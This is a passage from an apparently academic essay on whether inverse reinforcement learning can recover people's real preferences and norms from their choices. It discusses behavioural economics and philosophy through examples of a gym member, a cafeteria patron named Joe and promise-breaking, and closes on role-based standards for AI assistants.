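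They describe a decision by its set of options X and its "ancillary conditions" d. These are features such as the time of the decision or the choice of default, which may affect what people choose but which the analyst treats as irrelevant to the merits of the options. A person unambiguously chooses x over y if

y is not in C(X, d), for every (X, d) in which x and y are both available

where C(X, d) contains the options that the person is willing to choose. In other words, they never choose y when they could have x.

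This ranking can't contain a cycle. If x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, someone offered all three could choose none of them, because a better option would always be available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other ranking makes more distinctions without sometimes contradicting a choice.

The drawback is that the ranking often favours neither of two options. Under the softmax rule, people choose every option some of the time, so the ranking would never favour one option over another. An economist could avoid this by attributing the apparent noise to unseen reasons, since Bernheim and Rangel count a state such as hunger as part of what a person is choosing. But the woman's choices conflict even without noise. She chooses in advance to exercise at the gym that holds members to their plans, and she chooses on the evening to go home at the ordinary gym. If the time of the decision is an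 ancillary condition, neither option ranks unambiguously above the other.

To say more, the analyst has to discard some of the person's choices. Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices people make while misperceiving their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look left and step in front of a car coming from the right. They hadn't noticed the car, so nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. On addiction, Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence from neuroscience that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for forecasting rewards, and that this happens near cues associated with the drug. They would therefore give more weight to choices an addict makes away from those cues, such as arrangements to prevent later use.

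This could justify hiding the addicted smoker's cigarettes, using evidence that a record of smoking doesn't contain. It helps less with the gym, because when evening comes, the woman knows the drawbacks and benefits of going. Unless there is evidence that the sofa impairs her reasoning rather than just appealing to her, her choice that evening counts as much as her earlier one.

Asking her which choice should count doesn't settle the question. She has to answer before the evening or during it, so her answer comes from one of the two points of view in dispute. Bernheim and Rangel add that choosing between choices is itself a choice. Giving it special authority would need a justification, and basing that justification on another choice starts a regress.

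They also consider following whatever the person usually chooses and ignoring the exceptions, which is close to what maximum-entropy IRL does. They object that there are several ways to count what a person usually chooses. The woman plans to exercise on most days, but stays home on most of the evenings when she could go. The conditions in which people choose best may also be rare. Someone who usually misunderstands a pension form, but once had an adviser explain it, probably made the best choice that time.

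Another of their proposals is to keep only decisions that people make all at once and discard those they make in stages. For a standard model of impatient consumers, they prove that the best plan is then the one the person prefers at the very first moment. By analogy, the woman's view on the day she joins would prevail. The first self prevails because it is the only one whose ranking of the whole plan we can observe, not because it judges better. Nobody can choose the past, so no choice could reveal how the later selves would rank whole plans, including the parts that have already happened.

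### Mistakes that choices can reveal

Kőszegi and Rabin are more optimistic about inferring mistakes from choices. They start with decisions in which the person's aim is obvious, use them to find a false belief, and then use that belief to interpret other decisions.

In one example, a person bets on coin flips. After three heads in a row, she prefers a bet paying $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one paying $120 on heads and $90 on tails. If she cares only about the average payout, she must believe that the chance of tails is at least 54%. She makes the opposite mistake after three tails, and takes the better bet when she has seen no flips. This pattern suggests the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an outcome is "due" when it hasn't occurred for a while.

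After another three heads, she chooses between two bets that pay in fruit. The first pays 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails, and the second pays 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. She prefers the first. An analyst who assumed that she understood coins would find this puzzling, since both bets give an even chance of each fruit and the first pays one piece less. An analyst who knows about the fallacy can infer that she likes oranges better and thinks tails is more likely.

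The method works because everyone agrees that more money is better and that past coin flips don't affect the next one. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that an odd enough preference, such as enjoying bets on tails after three heads, would explain the same bets without any mistake. They reject it because the gambler's fallacy also predicts the bettor's behaviour in other situations, while the odd preference has to be invented after seeing the bets.

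Kőszegi and Rabin find the evidence less clear for self-control. Suppose someone keeps missing the gym but never accepts an arrangement that would hold her to her plans. She may wrongly expect to go without it, or she may know that she won't and dislike being bound. They note that simple choices can't distinguish these explanations. The arrangement might suit her very well in the first case but make her miserable in the second.

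### The case against an inner rational agent

Many economists think that a person's real preferences would emerge once the analyst had removed every false belief and error of reasoning. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) calls this approach "preference purification" and argues that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

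One of their examples is almost the same as fitting a biased planner and then removing the bias. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who earlier gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose fitting the answers with prospect theory, a model in which people distort probabilities and give losses extra weight. The doctor would then replace the fitted distortion parameters with those of a rational agent and choose the treatment that ranks highest under the corrected model.

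Infante and colleagues object that the psychology doesn't show that the corrected model represents the patient's own preferences. In experiments, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Psychologists can explain the gap by saying that people attend more to losses, without assuming that either price is the true one. If $7.12 is too high, some form of correct reasoning must lead to a lower figure, but nobody has described that reasoning.

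They contrast this with buying gas or electricity, where people often fail to choose the cheapest supplier of an identical product. They agree that this is a mistake, because almost everyone would accept an objective ranking of suppliers by price, whereas no such ranking exists for choosing between cake and fruit.

To test the idea, they imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They give him unlimited attention, knowledge, intelligence and self-control, but leave his feelings unchanged. He now knows exactly what each option would do for his health and how much he would enjoy it. If these considerations don't settle which is better overall, he makes no error by taking whichever attracts him more at the time, so even with perfect reasoning, his choice may still depend on the display.

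In the example, the preference that maximum-entropy IRL infers can depend on how the cafeteria displays the food, whether or not Joe is irrational. Suppose Joe takes cake on 70% of days when it is at the front and on 30% when it is at the back. An analyst who records the display infers a reward for cake that is 0.85 higher than for fruit when cake is at the front and 0.85 lower when it is at the back. An analyst who leaves the display out infers a single difference, which depends on how often cake is at the front. If it is there half the time, Joe seems indifferent. If it is there on nine days out of ten, he takes cake 66% of the time and seems to prefer it by 0.66. A manager who used this last estimate to decide what to put at the front would be basing her decision on the effect of her own earlier placement.

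### Hausman's reply and later concession

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thought that Joe's preference was sometimes obvious. If Joe cares about his health, knows that sugar is bad for him and deeply regrets eating it, an observer can conclude, without imagining a rational agent inside him, that he prefers fruit.

In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply by filling in more of Joe's life. He values his health, but also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict with themselves. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted bringing too little money to buy it. He weighs the same considerations in both places, and the setting changes how much each one matters to him. Asking which setting shows the true Joe may not help, because his answer may also depend on the setting.

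In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) conceded that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's influential case for "nudging" people towards better choices depends on an inner rational agent. Behavioural economists have found that people often construct their preferences when they need them, so there may be no earlier preference to uncover. Employees who join a pension scheme because it is the default might have been just as content if the default had been not to join.

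Hausman proposes instead that we judge choices by rules of thumb about what is generally good for people. A second helping of chocolate mousse is a mistake for a friend close to diabetes because it will probably harm her, whatever she "truly" prefers. A cafeteria can justify putting fruit at the front because fruit is healthier, health is good for most people, and mousse has no comparable general benefit.

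This standard applies whether or not the friend agrees, so it isn't sense (b). It concerns only what is good for her, not what she owes to others, so it isn't quite sense (c) either. Hausman admits that the rules leave open what well-being consists of and will be wrong for some people. They are good enough for a nudge, which people can easily ignore, but would be a much weaker basis for an assistant that cancelled someone's dessert. An analyst who built them into IRL would be supplying the standard instead of inferring it.

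### Which of her selves sets the standard?

The woman at the gym is in some ways like Joe at the mirror when she looks at her attendance record on a quiet Sunday. Her regret is real, but an evening at home after a hard day may also have a value that she doesn't feel on Sunday.

Unlike Joe, she makes a factual mistake. When she pays the fee, she expects to go. An observer can correct that forecast without deciding which of her selves is wiser. When she joins, she thinks that paying and then staying home is worse than not joining, and on Sunday she would agree. By evening she has already paid, and no choice she could make then would show that she was glad to have done so. The present arrangement is therefore a mistake by any standard for which there is evidence. Whether she should go more often or stop paying remains in dispute.

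Maximum-entropy IRL therefore makes two separate errors in her case. First, it gives joining a positive reward, although joining is only a cost to her. This is wrong whichever of her points of view we adopt. Second, it gives a visit a reward of −1. That is exactly what a visit is worth to her on the evening, but it is wrong to treat this one point of view as her whole view. A planner that adopted her Sunday view instead would need just as much justification.

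In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) had people state which principles of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then choose between lotteries. When their choices broke those principles, people could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit. So at least some people have standards that their first choices fail to meet, and this kind of evidence could help identify those standards.

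But a wish to be consistent would not tell the woman which choice to change. She could remove the conflict either by going as planned or by giving up the membership. Infante and colleagues add that someone who settles such a conflict may be creating a preference rather than discovering one they already had.

Better evidence would come from asking her about the gym in many conditions: on Sunday, on the sofa, just after a visit, and when she is tired. If she says even on the sofa that she would be glad to be made to go, then she never endorses her evening choice, and there is a stable answer in sense (b). If her answer changes with the setting, there may be no such answer for an estimator to find. Infante and colleagues claim only that we have no general reason to expect context-independent preferences, which leaves open that some people have them. A stable answer may well exist for the smoker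 who curses every cigarette but not for Joe and his cake.

### From what people do to what they ought to do

Suppose her answers never change. She would be happiest at home, says so in every mood, and stays in. Her father still needs someone to check on him, and perhaps she ought to go.

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. In IRL, an analyst can infer from her record and the softmax rule that staying in has the highest reward. To conclude that she ought to stay in, the analyst also needs the premise that people ought to do whatever has the highest fitted reward, and her record cannot support that premise, however many evenings it covers.

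In *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson argue that a machine that learns its values only by observing people commits the naturalistic fallacy, by which they mean deriving an "ought" from an "is". They propose using ethical reasoning to supply the principles and observation to supply the facts needed to apply them. For example, a principle might require people to help a parent who depends on them when the burden is small. Observation could then establish whether the father has anyone else to help him and how much of a burden a visit would be for his daughter.

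The charge is correct against anyone who treats a fitted reward as a moral authority. It isn't an objection to the estimator, because it would apply equally to a perfect estimate of a perfectly rational person's aims. A planner who uses the fit to forecast traffic derives no "ought". The proposal also leaves the hardest part, settling the principle, to philosophy, since people who agree about the father's situation can still disagree about the principle.

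Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz, in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017), argue that IRL itself doesn't capture how norms work, in particular their dependence on time and on what would have happened in other circumstances. Whether handing someone £50 repays a debt or is a bribe depends on what happened earlier, but the reward r(s, a) depends only on the present state and action. An analyst can fix this by adding the debt to the state, but must already know something about the norm to know that debts belong there and the colour of the banknote doesn't.

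People break norms that remain in force, which is a more serious difficulty for maximum-entropy IRL. If drivers exceed the limit on 60% of trips along an empty road, and speeding there has no later consequences, the fitted reward for speeding is 0.41 higher than for keeping to the limit, even though the limit has not changed. A reward fitted to behaviour measures how inclined people are to comply after weighing the norm against everything else they want.

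### Behaviour as evidence about norms

A defender can reply that behaviour can be evidence about norms without defining them. If experienced nurses nearly always wake a patient before giving an injection, there is probably a good reason for it. This inference assumes that nurses mostly know what they are doing, which is partly a judgement about their standards. The assumption is reasonable, and the gap between "is" and "ought" shows only that the inference needs such an assumption.

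Besides complying with norms or breaking them, people apologise, complain, punish and express regret, and an observer can record this behaviour too. These reactions are much better evidence of norms than whether people comply. A driver who speeds and then apologises to a frightened passenger, for example, shows that they recognise a norm.

The standard estimator would misinterpret apologies because it treats an apology as one more action with its own reward. Suppose someone breaks 30% of his promises and apologises for 95% of those he breaks. Suppose also that there is no discounting, and that the analyst assigns zero reward to keeping a promise and to staying silent after breaking one. The fitted reward for apologising is then 2.94. Because the prospect of apologising makes breaking a promise more attractive, the act of breaking it needs a separate reward of −3.84 to match the 30% rate.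 The fitted model therefore implies that he breaks some promises partly because he can then apologise. To learn from the apology that he thinks he did wrong, the analyst needs a model in which one action can express a judgement about another.

Even with such a model, apologies and sanctions would reveal the norms a community enforces, and those may be unjust. Neighbours might criticise a daughter for leaving her father alone for an evening but say nothing to her brother, who never visits. An observer could learn this rule accurately from their remarks. More remarks from the same neighbours wouldn't settle whether the rule is fair, which is a question about sense (c).

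### Standards that come with a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, concludes from the limits of preferences that developers should align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant. It also argues that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

For an assistant that helps people manage their subscriptions, the standard might be to point out a membership that its owner hardly uses and let her decide whether to keep it. Nobody would have to discover whether her Sunday self or her evening self is the real one. The assistant would still use her attendance record to judge when to speak. Maximum-entropy IRL could help by predicting whether she will start going again, but it would no longer determine what counts as helping her.

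Defenders of the proposal have to answer Hume's question too, since an agreement is also a fact about what people have done. They can say that a fair agreement binds the people who made it, while a record of their habits does not. That is a moral claim about agreements, and whether it holds depends on who took part. If the gym wrote the assistant's standard without asking its members, the assistant might follow the standard perfectly and never mention the unused membership.
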